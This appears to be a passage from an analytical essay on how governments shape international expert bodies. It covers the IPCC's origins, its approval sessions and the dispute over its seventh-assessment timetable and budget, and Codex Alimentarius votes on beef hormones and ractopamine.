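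In February 1989 the IPCC's bureau, the small elected committee that plans its work, set a deadline of August 1990 for the first report, and the panel met it. The report came almost five years after the Villach meeting, but the assessment took less than two of those years. Governments and UN agencies spent the rest deciding what kind of body to create.

### The chair of the responses group

The panel held its first plenary in November 1988. Tolba suggested three groups, on the science, the impacts and the policy responses, and most of the delegates agreed. They elected Bolin chair. The leading governments had settled the other posts beforehand. Britain took the science group, the Soviet Union took impacts, and the United States took responses.

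American agencies had argued over which group the United States should seek to chair. NASA and the weather and oceans agency, NOAA, wanted the science group, while the State Department and the EPA wanted the responses group, which the State Department's Frederick Bernthal came to chair. The panel then assigned Malta's questions about a convention to the responses group, so the United States also chaired the first official discussions of a treaty. No other intergovernmental forum for these discussions existed at the time.

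The value of the post became apparent at the bureau's first meeting. According to the meeting's official report, IPCC (1989), Malta complained that the responses group had not dealt with the General Assembly's requests on climate law, and offered to outline a legal strategy for a convention. "After considerable discussion", the bureau agreed that the matter was important, passed it to the responses group's steering group and put it on the agenda for the plenary in June. Malta kept the subject under discussion, but an American-led committee would handle it. At the same meeting, the American delegation asked the bureau to discuss the panel's legal status and its relationship to its two parent agencies.

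The United States used the chair to promote its preferred kind of treaty. At the group's 1990 meeting in Washington, a White House lawyer and a senior Justice Department official gave a seminar on a "comprehensive approach", which would count all greenhouse gases together. This would let the United States claim credit for cuts it had already promised under the Montreal Protocol, because some chemicals that damage the ozone layer are also greenhouse gases. The European Community disliked the idea. Skodvin, citing other researchers, adds that the Americans reportedly used their position to argue that their domestic policies were working and that there was no need to hurry.

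Yet not everyone in the American government saw the chair as a way to slow things down. In February 1989 Bernthal sent a colleague briefing papers containing the sentence "We simply cannot wait" and the argument that the cost of inaction was too high. Wampler concludes that the new George H. W. Bush administration arrived planning to lead on climate but retreated as business opposition grew. Both sides in Washington found the chair useful, and its use changed as the balance between them shifted.

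Skodvin suggests that the arrangement also protected the scientists. Governments that wanted to argue about a treaty could do so in the responses group, which acted as a "buffer" for the science group while the panel was new and vulnerable.

### Did Washington want to rein in the scientists?

In June 1988, five months before the IPCC's first plenary, some 300 scientists and officials met in Toronto at a conference sponsored by the Canadian government, the WMO and UNEP. They called on governments to cut carbon dioxide emissions by 20 per cent from 1988 levels by 2005. The panel can be read as the governments' answer. A bibliography on climate governance published by Open Philanthropy, an American foundation, describes it as created to "reassert governmental control" over the scientific process. The atmospheric scientist Michael Oppenheimer, who took part in the Bellagio and Toronto meetings,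 wrote in 1989 that Toronto had provided the impetus for the panel.

Agrawala shows that this order of events is wrong. The process began in Washington in 1986, and the WMO passed its resolutions a year before the Toronto conference. A decision by UNEP's governing body confirms this, because it supports an "ad hoc intergovernmental mechanism" and describes the conference as an event that Canada will host in June 1988 (UNEP, 1987). Agrawala allows that the conference and that year's hot American summer may have increased interest in the panel, but they did not cause governments to create it.

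The dates do not rule out a wish to control scientists, however, because Villach had already given officials reason to worry. The Energy Department was demanding control in 1986 when it complained that no government had prepared the Villach report. In *How the IPCC Got Started*, a 2007 blog post, Oppenheimer recalls a letter that William Nitze, a senior State Department official, wrote a few years after the events. Nitze explained that the government had supported the panel partly to stop activist scientists, including Oppenheimer's circle, from controlling the policy agenda.

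The letter is valuable because Nitze's department was on the side that favoured a convention, so the two motives could exist in the same office. But it is a second-hand recollection, and the man who reports it is crediting his own influence. Oppenheimer's circle began its meetings in 1987, after Washington had started work on the proposal. Its activities might explain why American officials kept supporting the panel while working out the details, but they cannot explain the original idea.

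Agrawala's account of the panel as a compromise between agencies that wanted different things is the more convincing. It explains why the United States supported a body that could lead to a treaty, whereas a simple wish for control does not. Control was still one of the things the compromise provided. The bargain resembles those Moe found behind American regulators.

### What the panel led to

The panel's first report, in 1990, predicted that without new policies the world would warm faster in the next century than at any time in the past 10,000 years. Oppenheimer supposes that the Reagan administration had expected scientists to take years to reach a conclusion and then express it obscurely. Negotiations on the climate convention followed, and 154 states signed it in Rio de Janeiro in June 1992.

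Jean Ripert, the French diplomat who chaired the negotiations until 1993, told Agrawala that the convention would "definitely not" have been possible without the IPCC. He thought that because the IPCC was intergovernmental, many government officials had learned about the problem and become more willing to negotiate. The responses group had also drafted possible elements of a treaty, so the negotiators did not have to start from nothing.

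Ripert was not neutral, since he had chaired the panel's committee on the participation of developing countries. Nobody can test his claim directly, because public concern about the climate was also rising for other reasons, including the drought of 1988 and the discovery of the ozone hole. But the attendance figures support the part about education. The number of countries from outside the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, that attended the plenary rose from 14 in 1988 to 48 in 1990. An advisory group of six could not have reached so many ministries.

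The growth came too late to satisfy some governments. Brazil, Mexico and others distrusted a panel in which developing countries had so far played a small part, and they did not see climate change as a purely technical matter. They wanted the General Assembly to run the treaty talks, and the United States eventually agreed. In December 1990 the Assembly created a separate negotiating committee. Tolba also lost out, because UNEP and the WMO had set up a small task force in 1989, hoping to prepare a convention quietly, as UNEP had done for ozone.

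The panel's mandate changed as a result. IPCC (2007), a summary of the panel's terms of reference by its secretariat, shows that in 1990 UNEP's governing body asked the panel to do scientific and technical work in support of the negotiations. Analyses of policy options replaced the earlier task of formulating response strategies. Developing countries had moved the political decisions to a forum where they had more influence, and the panel became more strictly an adviser. The United States, which had chaired the old responses group, was not the main force behind the change.

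The United States got some of what its reluctant agencies wanted. Its negotiators rejected binding targets and timetables, and the convention contains only a non-binding aim of returning emissions to 1990 levels by the end of the century. It is doubtful that the panel delayed a stronger treaty. Agrawala argues that the science in 1985 was about as solid as the ozone science had been when governments signed the Vienna Convention, so a bare framework treaty was conceivable. But a group of influential governments backed the ozone treaty before talks began, and no such group existed for climate. Action on climate also threatened the energy sector of every economy. A treaty was unlikely anyway during the time the panel took, and the panel used that time to bring in governments that the negotiations would need.

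The AGGG was more independent than the IPCC, and its recommendations were much bolder. The workshops held in its name helped prepare the Toronto conference, whose target attracted wide publicity. But no government had agreed to the target or was obliged to respond to it, and by 2005 global emissions were more than a third above their 1988 level. The IPCC's conclusions were more cautious, but governments had approved them. Bolin, who served on both bodies, had asked a colleague, "Don't you think global credibility demands global representation?" The AGGG met for the last time in 1990, at the conference where the IPCC presented its first report.

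## Approving the text, the calendar and the budget: governments inside the IPCC

Volunteer scientists write the IPCC's reports. Governments may not edit the chapters, but they take part in almost every other stage of an assessment, which usually lasts five to seven years. Three working groups each write a long report: one on the physical science, one on impacts and adaptation, and one on mitigation, which means cutting emissions. A synthesis report then draws on all three. Each of the four reports has a Summary for Policymakers.

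### Outlines, authors and reviews

Experts propose an outline for each report, and the plenary has to agree on it before anyone writes a chapter. Because the outline sets what the authors must cover, a government can influence even chapters it cannot edit. It can also quote the outline years later, as Saudi Arabia and the European Union did in 2018. The panel agreed the outlines for its seventh assessment report (AR7) in Hangzhou, China, in early 2025. The panel's chair, Jim Skea, said afterwards that the talks "had some of the quality of an approval session", according to Carbon Brief's *Ongoing failure to agree AR7 timeline is 'unprecedented' in IPCC history* (2025).

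Saudi Arabia does not always want the panel to cover less. The Hangzhou meeting could not agree on the outline of a separate guide to measuring carbon dioxide removal because of a proposed chapter on removal from oceans, lakes and rivers. Saudi Arabia wanted the guide to cover every technique that experts recognise. Antigua and Barbuda, France and Germany wanted the chapter out because they doubted that the marine techniques were effective, legal or safe. In Lima that October, the panel dropped the chapter and agreed to hold an expert meeting on some of the techniques instead. Dropping the chapter eased no obvious burden on France or Germany, so it was not steering in the sense used here, but they narrowed a scientific document by the same means a reluctant state would use.

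Governments and observer organisations nominate authors, and the elected scientists who lead each working group choose among them. The choice matters because authors help to write the part of the report that delegates cannot change later. *Saudis, US drive strife inside global climate science body* (Mathiesen, 2025) reports that a proposal in June 2025 to appoint an employee of Saudi Aramco, the state oil company, as an author of the mitigation report was criticised as "political capture". A Saudi spokesperson replied that the country, like other members, worked to ensure that the panel's output reflected rigorous science. The employee could not have controlled a chapter alone, since an author has to persuade co-authors and respond to reviewers' comments. The objection was mainly to the conflict of interest. Of the authors chosen for the mitigation report, 52 per cent come from developing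 countries and 59 per cent are new to the IPCC.

Experts then review the first draft, experts and governments the second, and governments alone the third and final one. Written comments are the least visible way to influence a report, and they favour governments with enough staff to read long drafts closely. A ministry with one climate official may not engage with the text until the approval session, when its authors are least willing to change it.

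### Line-by-line approval

At the approval session, a delegate who dislikes a sentence asks for a change, and the authors accept it, refuse it or suggest other wording. If the plenary cannot agree, the chair sends the sentence to a small side meeting, which delegates call a huddle, or to a more formal contact group. The authors "hold the pen", according to Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 13–19 March 2023* (2023) on the approval of the sixth assessment's synthesis. Governments cannot change a finding, but they can ask for a different selection of findings or for a qualification that appears in the long reports.

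The authors also decide how much confidence to assign to each finding. When Ecuador questioned the label "high confidence" on a sentence about recent warming and India asked to delete the sentence, the chair, Hoesung Lee, reminded them that such labels were the authors' responsibility. Governments that want a stronger text face the same limits. When Mexico and Chile asked for a mention of cutting black carbon, or soot, the authors replied that it had not been assessed for the scenarios in question.

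Saudi Arabia has tested these limits for three decades. In Madrid in 1995 it tried to block a sentence stating that humans were already affecting the climate. Lobbyists from the United States supported it, according to *Decades of Systematic Obstructionism* (Depledge, De Pryck and Roberts, 2023). The Saudi delegation skipped some of the small meetings held to settle the wording. The plenary nevertheless agreed that the balance of evidence suggested "a discernible human influence on global climate", which became the best-known sentence of the second assessment.

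In Incheon in 2018, the panel overcame a Saudi objection by threatening to record it in a footnote. The panel's rules allow the chairs to override an objection from one or a few countries in this way. According to *S. Arabia backs down from blocking UN climate report*, the chairs turned to the footnote only after six hours of talks on the final Saturday and a huddle had failed.

Depledge and colleagues write that Saudi Arabia, unlike many Western countries, does not worry about harming its reputation by obstructing climate talks. If so, fear of embarrassment alone would not have moved it in Incheon. More likely, it gave way because the footnote made its objection useless. The sentence would have appeared anyway, with a footnote recording Saudi Arabia's isolation, and the country could no longer have delayed the report. By then it had also won some changes in the wording. The threat of a footnote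 works only against a government that is nearly alone, because a footnote listing twenty countries would make the finding look disputed.

The official reports of IPCC sessions do not identify who said what, and Germany, Belgium and France objected to this in Bangkok in March 2026. Saudi Arabia opposed counting the speakers on each side and suggested describing each one only as from a developed or a developing country. India argued that under consensus the number of speakers for or against a position did not matter. The panel put off approving the reports of its three previous sessions, as Earth Negotiations Bulletin's *Summary report, 24–27 March 2026* (2026) records.

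### What changed between draft and summary

One way to measure governments' influence is to compare a text before and after its approval session. Climate Home News' *Saudi Arabia dilutes fossil fuel phase out language with techno fixes* did this for the 2022 summary on mitigation, using a draft dated 16 March. The draft had 41 pages, and the approved version, finished in early April, had 63.

Much of the growth concerned carbon capture and storage (CCS), which traps carbon dioxide from power plants or factories and buries it. A new section described CCS as an option for cutting emissions that could also let the world use fossil fuels for longer. The word "unabated" was added to references to moving away from coal, oil and gas. Warnings about the risks of removing carbon dioxide from the air became milder. European governments tried and failed to stop the changes, but the summary still called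 for "a substantial reduction in overall fossil fuel use".

Such a comparison shows what changed but not who changed it, and some of the extra pages came from other disputes. Climate Home News attributed the CCS wording to Saudi Arabia, relying on sources close to the closed talks. The attribution is credible for "unabated", because Hughes's study of the approval sessions separately counted Saudi interventions on that word. A summary's length is also a poor measure of its strength, since authors often settle a dispute by adding a sentence that each side wants.

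The United States and China removed a figure from the same summary after disagreeing over it, though it remained in the full report. The figure showed that developing countries would need on average four to seven times more money each year until 2030 to cut emissions in line with limiting warming to 2°C. The United States opposed separating developed from developing countries in the figure, while China insisted on it.

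Earth Negotiations Bulletin's account of the 2023 session makes it possible to follow individual requests, because it names the countries that spoke in plenary. These are some of them:

| Who asked | Request | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Saudi Arabia | Limit a statement about emissions from existing fossil fuel infrastructure to plants "without additional abatement" | Accepted |
| China | Add that emissions grew more slowly in the 2010s than in the 2000s | Accepted |
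| India | Delete a sentence saying that carbon dioxide levels were the highest in at least two million years | 19 countries objected and the sentence stayed |
| France, with 15 supporters | Add a figure tracing the path from emissions to warming | Saudi Arabia, India and China objected and the figure stayed out |
| Denmark, Norway and Germany | Say that solar and wind power are now cheaper than fossil fuels in many regions | Saudi Arabia objected and the authors offered a weaker sentence about costs, which passed |

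France had far more support than India, but neither could change the draft. To alter the text, a delegation has to persuade the authors and then everyone else. This protects the text from most attacks, but it also lets a few governments block additions that most delegations want. A delegation does best when it asks for a true statement that also serves its interests. Saudi Arabia's request about abatement succeeded partly because the report on mitigation already contained similar language.

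Countries' alignments changed with the subject. China was among those who opposed removing a mention of the carbon budget for 2°C, the amount of carbon dioxide the world can still emit before exceeding that limit, from a headline statement, but it was removed during the session. Rich countries wanted less said about money. Switzerland, supported by the United States, asked to delete a sentence about shortfalls in climate finance for developing countries, arguing that climate finance had no common definition. Saudi Arabia defended the sentence as factual. The United States also opposed adding figures on the per-person emissions of developed countries. Quartz mentions Norway, a large oil and gas producer, among the countries that weakened the language on cutting emissions.

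Tiredness also affected the result. On the last day, China asked why "developing countries" had become "developing regions" in one paragraph. An author replied that the authors were "as depleted as delegates" and could not remember, and they restored the original wording. By then no African delegate was left in the room, and the remaining governments agreed informally to leave the text alone unless a change was essential.

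### The chapters behind the summary

Approval sessions leave the working groups' long reports largely intact, unlike the summaries, because governments accept the long reports as a whole. The United States and China removed the finance figure from the 2022 summary, but a similar one appeared in the longer version of the 2023 synthesis. The Netherlands, Switzerland, Canada and the United States asked the panel to remove it because governments had not approved it for the summary a year earlier. China and Mexico wanted to keep it. The panel adopted the page with the figure, and the United States put its opposition on the record.

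The synthesis is the long report most exposed to government influence, because governments go through it page by page. In 2023 Saudi Arabia asked the authors to delete a sentence from it, saying the sentence had already been cut from the summary. An author answered that they had cut it from the summary only to save space. Switzerland argued that the longer report need not match the summary, though the summary must be based on the longer report. If the Saudi argument had become a general rule, every sentence that a government got removed from the summary would also have been removed from the longer report.

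Researchers and officials can therefore still consult the intact chapters to find what a government removed from the summary. Most readers do not, and Earth Negotiations Bulletin expected the 2023 summary to be the panel's most widely read output. The chapters also stay within the outlines that governments approved years earlier.

### From wording to dates

Softening a summary takes a lot of work, and its authors can refuse the changes. A report has less influence if it comes out after the decision it was meant to inform, however strong its wording. Since 2024 the panel's hardest fight has been over when to publish the three working group reports of the seventh assessment.

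Under the Paris Agreement, the 2015 climate treaty, governments assess their collective progress every five years in a global stocktake and are supposed to use the result when they set new national targets. The first stocktake ended in Dubai in 2023 and drew heavily on the IPCC's sixth assessment. The second will end at the UN climate conference in November 2028. Governments meeting in Dubai invited the IPCC to consider how best to align its work with this second stocktake.

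The panel used to settle its timetable with little argument. In the first six assessments, agreeing on one took between seven months and just under two years, according to a table in Carbon Brief's *Q&A* on the standoff. The seventh assessment began in July 2023, and more than three years later governments have agreed only that the synthesis report should come out in 2029. They failed to agree on dates for the working group reports in Istanbul and Sofia in 2024, Hangzhou and Lima in 2025, and Bangkok in March 2026.

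In Lima the working group leaders offered a compromise that extended the review periods and spread out the approval sessions but kept all three reports in 2028. Most countries favoured a schedule that fitted the stocktake, but Carbon Brief reports that Earth Negotiations Bulletin described the opposition as "smaller, but growing". The offer, which Grenada called a "compromise of a compromise", also failed.

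Some of the delay came from Skea rather than from the countries that wanted more time. He had left the timetable off the provisional agenda for Bangkok because he saw no sign that governments would change their positions. Saudi Arabia, India, China, Russia, South Africa and Kenya were among those that demanded a discussion, and they got one. Saudi Arabia warned that waiting until the next session might leave the panel without an approved budget. Some governments with little money had already decided not to attend because the timetable was not on the agenda.

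The sixth attempt came in Addis Ababa in October 2026. A contact group produced seven possible timetables and reduced them to four (Bomzan, 2026, *Suspended 65th session of the IPCC to resume in December*).

| Option | Physical science | Impacts and adaptation | Mitigation |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | May 2028 | July 2028 | September 2028 |
| 2 | May 2028 | September 2028 | February 2029 |
| 3 | May 2028 | April 2029 | July 2029 |
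| 4 | April 2028 | July 2028 | October 2028 |

Options 1 and 4 would deliver all three reports before the closing conference of the stocktake. Option 2 would deliver the mitigation report too late for the conference, and option 3 would deliver both the impacts and mitigation reports too late. Option 3 matches submissions from Saudi Arabia and India, and Russia called it ideal. Skea suspended the session on the Friday evening without a decision and called this a "profound disappointment", according to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026) on the meeting.

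### The case for 2028 and the case for waiting

Supporters of the 2028 schedule argue that the stocktake needs the best available science, especially the reports on impacts and mitigation. Bill Hare, who heads the research group Climate Analytics, told Carbon Brief that during the first stocktake IPCC authors were able to push back when governments disputed how far their pledges fell short. Vanuatu argued that delay would itself harm poor countries by sending them into important negotiations without the evidence. Skea pointed out that, under the panel's own rules, its sessions should fit with related international meetings as far as possible. The schedule is not unusually short, since the whole cycle would last about six and a half years, roughly as long as the fifth assessment. The sixth took longer partly because of the pandemic and an unusual number of special reports.

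The countries that want more time argue that developing countries have limited capacity. Kenya called a slower timetable a "great equaliser". Its representative to the panel, Patricia Nying'uro, said that scientists in developing countries need time to research and publish before the reports' cut-off date. Overlapping reviews would force small ministries to read two long drafts at once. India said in Addis Ababa that its concerns were about these scientists' participation, not logistics. China and South Africa also argued that the faster schedule would put pressure on developing countries or make the reports less representative.

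These governments also argue that the stocktake should not set the IPCC's calendar. India called the stocktake "extraneous" to the panel, and Saudi Arabia said the panel's mandate was broader than supplying it. They have some support in the record. According to Bomzan, the panel considered the mismatch between its cycle and the stocktake as early as 2017, but the task group it set up could not agree on a solution. Bomzan writes for the Third World Network, which is sympathetic to the slower schedule, but takes this point from a paper prepared for Skea.

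Another weakness of the case for 2028 is that even the faster options are already late. The stocktake's technical phase, in which experts discuss the evidence, ends in June 2028. Under all four options, only the physical science report would be out by then, and the other two could at best reach ministers in the final political phase. Matti Goldberg, a former official of the climate convention's secretariat, told Carbon Brief that some governments would say the reports had arrived too late to use.

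Governments could also use other sources, as they did in the first stocktake, when they cited the UN Environment Programme's annual reports on the gap between pledges and targets. But no government has approved those reports line by line, so a minister can dismiss them more easily.

Developing countries are divided on the question. Basu (2026) notes in *IPCC breaks budget deadlock, but impasse over its report timeline continues* that the Alliance of Small Island States and the group of Least Developed Countries both pressed for 2028. Many of their members have smaller delegations than India or Saudi Arabia. Lindsey Fielder-Cook, who observed the Lima session for the Quaker UN Office, thought the objectors had genuine concerns about equity, but some of their complaints about capacity masked unstated reasons. De Pryck likewise told Carbon Brief that there was clearly obstruction but the comments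 on inclusion were also legitimate.

The capacity argument is stronger from Kenya than from Saudi Arabia. Kenya has no large oil industry to protect and has consistently asked for time to do research. Saudi Arabia has used procedural complaints for thirty years, and its preferred date would keep the mitigation report out of the stocktake. A fair test of the objectors' motives would be to offer them money, staff and a later cut-off for new research while keeping the 2028 dates. The Lima compromise offered some extra review time but far less than that, so its rejection is weak evidence of their motives. Whatever their reasons, later reports would ease the pressure on every government with a weak target, including some that argued for 2028.

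Deciding by consensus also helps governments that want delay. If governments cannot agree on a sentence, the meeting can record the dissent and publish. It can't set a date over objections in the same way, because governments have to attend the sessions, review the drafts and pay for both. The chairs also couldn't treat the objectors as a few isolated countries, since well over a dozen countries supported them in Lima. In early 2026 Skea said that publishing in 2028 would be possible only if the panel decided by the end of 2026.

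### The budget as leverage

Authors kept working without a timetable, and the panel approved their meetings one year at a time. Skea had called this the "worst option" in Lima, but it was workable while the competing schedules required the same meetings. The schedules begin to diverge in 2027, so a budget for that year would have to fund one or another. In Addis Ababa some governments rejected budget proposals because they seemed to favour a particular timetable, and the session ended without a budget.

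The panel was already short of income. It depends on voluntary contributions from governments and support from its parent organisations. In the first half of 2025 it received 1.2 million Swiss francs and spent 2.9 million. Norway gave the most of any country, 244,000 francs, and Cambodia gave 213 francs. The United States, which had supplied 30 per cent of all direct contributions since 1988, gave nothing. The World Meteorological Organization wanted 300,000 francs for administrative help that it had previously provided for free.

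The trust fund had started 2025 with 17.8 million francs, but the secretariat may not spend the money it has without an agreed budget, as Fabrice Lambert, a Chilean delegate, explained. The immediate danger in late 2026 was therefore legal as much as financial. Without a budget, meetings of authors and of the panel itself would have had to stop. Berwyn (2026), in *Global Science Panel Hits Roadblocks Ahead of COP31 Climate Summit*, reported in November that scientists working on the reports had warned about both the money and the timetable in an open letter.

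The panel resumed the session online in early December. According to Carbon Brief's *Q&A* (2026), more than 30 African countries had written to the secretariat beforehand about unreliable electricity and internet connections, and a negotiator from Chad said that fewer than ten African countries managed to take part. Depledge and colleagues treat Saudi Arabia's refusal to negotiate online during the pandemic as a delaying tactic, but the low African attendance in December shows that objections to meeting online can be valid.

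Early on 4 December governments agreed on a partial budget for 2027, which Skea called a "severe compromise". They put off the timetable talks again, until a session in Singapore in March. In its press release, the panel welcomed the consensus. Robert Vautard, a co-chair of the physical science group, called the release "misleading" because the work could continue only under very difficult conditions, according to Carbon Brief's *IPCC 'agrees' 2027 budget, but defers AR7 timeline talks* (2026). Carbon Brief also heard that the decision covered work only up to the Singapore session and postponed other milestones. If so, the countries that want a slower schedule will have the same leverage in March.

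The 2028 schedule is no longer achievable under Skea's own deadline. That deadline may have some slack, since in late 2025 the authors were still working towards approval sessions between May and July 2028. But each postponement uses up some of that slack, so the governments that prefer 2029 can get most of what they want without persuading the others.

### Did the American departure make decisions easier?

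CarbonCopy's *Between urgency and inclusion* recounts that the United States pulled out of the Hangzhou session in February 2025, days before it began. The United States announced its exit from the panel the following January. The remaining members may find it easier to agree when a powerful member with unusual preferences leaves, and the United States had often been such a member. In 2022 and 2023 it fought over finance, equity and the distinction between developed and developing countries.

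The absence of the United States has not settled the timetable dispute. The panel failed to agree twice with the United States in the room, in Istanbul and Sofia, and four more times in person without it. Its absence may have helped the objectors. In 2023 American delegates had often sided with European and small island states, for example in defending the sentence saying that carbon dioxide levels were the highest in two million years. Yao Zhe of Greenpeace East Asia told Carbon Brief that the countries opposing the 2028 schedule were gaining influence because climate diplomacy lacked leaders.

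The comparison is a weak test. The stakes rose for both sides as the stocktake approached, and opposition grew over the same period. The United States had never been the main opponent of the 2028 schedule, so its departure could hardly have removed the obstacle. Losing American money probably made the budget a more powerful bargaining tool, but the December crisis would have arisen anyway because governments had not authorised any spending.

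The departure should matter more when the panel returns to approving summaries. Without American delegates, India, China and Brazil will face one fewer opponent when they ask for text on historical emissions and climate finance, although Switzerland, Canada and others have also objected to such text. Small island states will have one fewer large country defending strong statements about the physical science. A special report on cities, due in 2027, should be the first to be approved line by line since the United States stopped attending.

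## Fighting over votes once standards gain legal force: Codex Alimentarius

Until 1995, a government could ignore a food standard from the Codex Alimentarius Commission without breaking any law, just as it can ignore an IPCC summary. Codex meetings were fairly calm then. That year a trade agreement made the standards useful in legal disputes, and governments began coming to Codex to get standards adopted or to block them.

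### How a voluntary standard gained legal force

In the early decades, a member that disliked a proposed standard let the others adopt it and said it would not apply the standard itself, according to *Scientification of Politics or Politicization of Science* (Lin 2013). The rules allowed a simple majority to adopt a text, but members normally waited for consensus. *The Impacts and Implications of Post-1995 Linkages* (Thomas 2006) describes the Codex of this period as a "gentlemen's club". In 1991, however, members voted down residue limits for growth hormones in beef. Trade negotiators were by then already drafting the agreement that would give Codex standards legal force.

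That text, the World Trade Organization's Agreement on the Application of Sanitary and Phytosanitary Measures (the SPS Agreement), took effect in January 1995. Its drafters wanted to stop governments from using health rules to shelter their farmers from competition, so they needed a neutral way to tell real health rules from disguised trade barriers. For food safety, they chose Codex standards. The WTO presumes that a national rule is lawful if it conforms to a Codex standard. Another member can challenge a stricter rule, which the country may then have to defend with a scientific risk assessment. If the country loses and keeps the rule anyway, the WTO can let the winner raise tariffs on the loser's exports.

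Ignoring a Codex standard can therefore be expensive. A country that exports meat raised with a certain drug gains if Codex sets a residue limit for that drug, because foreign bans become harder to defend. A country that bans the drug is better off if Codex sets no limit.

A food safety standard that Codex adopts by one vote may have the same formal standing as a unanimous one. In 2002, in a dispute over which fish may be sold as sardines, the WTO's Appellate Body declined to examine how Codex had adopted its standard. The case fell under a different WTO agreement from the one that covers food safety, but Alemanno and Capodieci (2012), in *Testing the Limits of Global Food Governance*, see good reasons to extend the ruling to food safety.

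The legal change was smaller than it may appear, though. A WTO representative told the Codex Alimentarius Commission in the late 1990s that governments might have to justify their national measures even where no Codex text existed. A ban without scientific support was therefore already open to challenge, but a Codex limit strengthens the challenger's case.

Participation in Codex votes grew after 1995. In the July 1995 vote on beef hormones, 69 governments voted or abstained, compared with 143 in a similar vote in 2012 and 148 in 2023. The WTO link is probably not the only cause, since Codex also gained members over those years.

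Delegations include people from outside government. In 2012 the United States sent 24 people, eight of them non-governmental advisers, according to USDA's *Delegate's Report, 35th Session of the Codex Alimentarius Commission* (2012). Lin, drawing on earlier research, notes that industry representatives make up most of the observers and also sit in national delegations. Consumer groups take part too, and at the 2022 session a European consumers' federation did much of the speaking for the EU side, according to Agri-Pulse, an American farm news service.

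### The first test: hormones in beef

In July 1995 the Commission voted again on limits for the hormones that some farmers use to fatten cattle. The limits passed by 33 votes to 29, with 7 abstentions. If two governments had switched sides, the vote would have tied at 31 and the limits would have failed.

The European Union had banned these hormones in both domestic and imported meat since 1988. Hansard (1995), the parliamentary record, shows that a British minister told Parliament in October 1995 that Codex limits did not bind members. In March 1996 EU agriculture ministers re-enacted the ban and added rules on beta-agonists, a class of growth promoters that Codex members would later fight over. Britain argued against the move because WTO talks with the United States were about to begin, according to Hansard (1996), but every other member state agreed.

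The United States and Canada challenged the ban at the WTO and won. The panel that first heard the case read the SPS Agreement as imposing a general duty to match Codex standards. The Appellate Body rejected that reading in 1998 but still ruled against the EU, because the EU had not based its ban on a risk assessment. The EU kept the ban, and in 1999 the WTO allowed the United States to retaliate against $116.8 million of European trade a year. Ten years later the two sides settled, with the EU keeping the ban but agreeing to import more American beef from untreated cattle.

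The EU lost because it lacked a risk assessment, which it would have needed with or without a Codex limit. The 1995 vote may therefore have mattered less than the fight over it suggests. But it gave the exporters a respected text to cite and showed them that a bare majority was enough to adopt a standard.

The United States also lost a vote in the late 1990s, when the Commission adopted a set of guidelines by 46 to 16, with 7 abstentions. The American delegation, supported by Chile, India, the Philippines and the United Arab Emirates, called it "highly inappropriate" to adopt them before members had studied what the guidelines meant for national law under the WTO agreements. The EU later made a similar complaint about hurried voting when it was on the losing side.

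### What the experts decide and what governments decide

Codex separates risk assessment, the scientific estimate of how dangerous a substance is at a given dose, from risk management, the decision about what to do. The Joint FAO/WHO Expert Committee on Food Additives (JECFA), a group of independent scientists, assesses the risks of veterinary drugs and food additives. The World Health Organization (WHO) recruits JECFA's toxicologists, and the Food and Agriculture Organization (FAO) recruits its residue specialists.

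A proposal goes through eight steps. A member or a committee suggests the work, and JECFA then estimates an acceptable daily intake, the amount of a substance that a person can consume every day for a lifetime without appreciable risk. JECFA uses that figure and data on how much meat people eat to recommend a maximum residue limit for each type of tissue. Governments comment on the draft twice, and a committee of governments on veterinary drug residues, hosted by the United States, can amend it. At step 8 the Commission adopts the limit, rejects it or puts it on hold.

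Governments at Codex vote only on what to do with JECFA's assessment and, unlike those at the IPCC, do not change its text. JECFA can also disappoint exporters. In 1993, when it first considered ractopamine, a growth promoter for livestock, it found the evidence insufficient to set an acceptable daily intake.

The boundary is weak because JECFA relies heavily on data from the companies that make the drugs, and governments choose which drugs it assesses. In 2012 the EU and others opposed putting zilpaterol, another growth promoter, on the list for assessment. Keeping it off would have left no assessment for anyone to cite. They argued that the EU would block the standard anyway, so an assessment would waste time and money. The United States replied that nobody should judge a substance before the scientists had assessed it. The FAO's lawyer advised that drugs meeting the criteria had always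 gone on the list, and the Commission added zilpaterol.

### Ractopamine: the fight over whether to vote

Ractopamine, made by Elanco, then part of the American drug company Eli Lilly, makes pigs and cattle heavier and leaner by shifting nutrients from fat to muscle. Farmers feed it to the animals in the last weeks before slaughter, with no waiting period for residues to clear. JECFA set an acceptable daily intake in 2004, based partly on a study of human heart responses sponsored by Eli Lilly. It confirmed its conclusions in 2006, and again in 2010 after reviewing new data from China. The proposed limits reached step 8 in 2008 and stayed there for four years.

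The United States, Brazil and Canada, all large meat exporters, led the supporters. They argued that the scientists had answered the question three times, and that refusing to act on the answer would undermine every other science-based standard. USTR (2011), a statement by the American trade office, added that countries without their own laboratories rely on Codex limits. It also made the commercial interest explicit by accusing the EU, China, Thailand and Taiwan of imposing "unjustified trade barriers" on American beef and pork.

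The EU, China and Russia were among the opponents. A 2009 European Food Safety Authority report had strongly criticised the data behind the daily intake. The EU also argued that Codex had to consider other matters affecting consumers. When members of a WTO committee asked what those matters were, the EU replied that they should be discussed in Codex (University of Reading, 2011).

China objected more specifically that its consumers eat pig organs, where residues collect. Under the proposed limits, 200 grams of pork muscle could contain 2 micrograms of ractopamine, while 200 grams of kidney could contain 18. JECFA had allowed for differences between tissues but had not yet proposed a limit for lung, so China had a valid but narrow point. China also noted that it and the EU together produced about 70 per cent of the world's pork, and questioned the credibility of a pork standard that neither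 supported.

Both opponents also had commercial reasons. They barred their own farmers from using the drug, so those farmers would have had to compete with treated imports that cost less to produce. By one estimate, the gain from ractopamine was about $8 per head of cattle.

The EU, China and Russia were clearly steering, because they used their membership to try to block a text that would make their bans harder to defend. The exporters wanted Codex to act, but they tried to restrict what it could consider. In the parallel dispute over rBST, a hormone that raises milk production, the American delegation argued that animal health and welfare were outside the mandate. That reading would also exclude reports of harm to pigs from ractopamine. US Food and Drug Administration data linked ractopamine to more such reports than any other veterinary drug, though the agency did not consider this proof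 that the drug was the cause. The American reading kept a possible harm of the exporters' farming methods out of the decision, much as Saudi Arabia had tried to keep national pledges out of an IPCC report.

By July 2011 the Commission was debating the limits for the fourth year running. The chair had convened a group to look for a compromise, but the EU complained that the process had not always been neutral or transparent (Codex Alimentarius Commission, 2011). The United States demanded a roll-call vote, while Australia, Brazil and Canada suggested a secret ballot. Russia, China, India and the EU warned that any vote could permanently split Codex. This account of the positions comes from a campaign group that attended, because the official report is less detailed.

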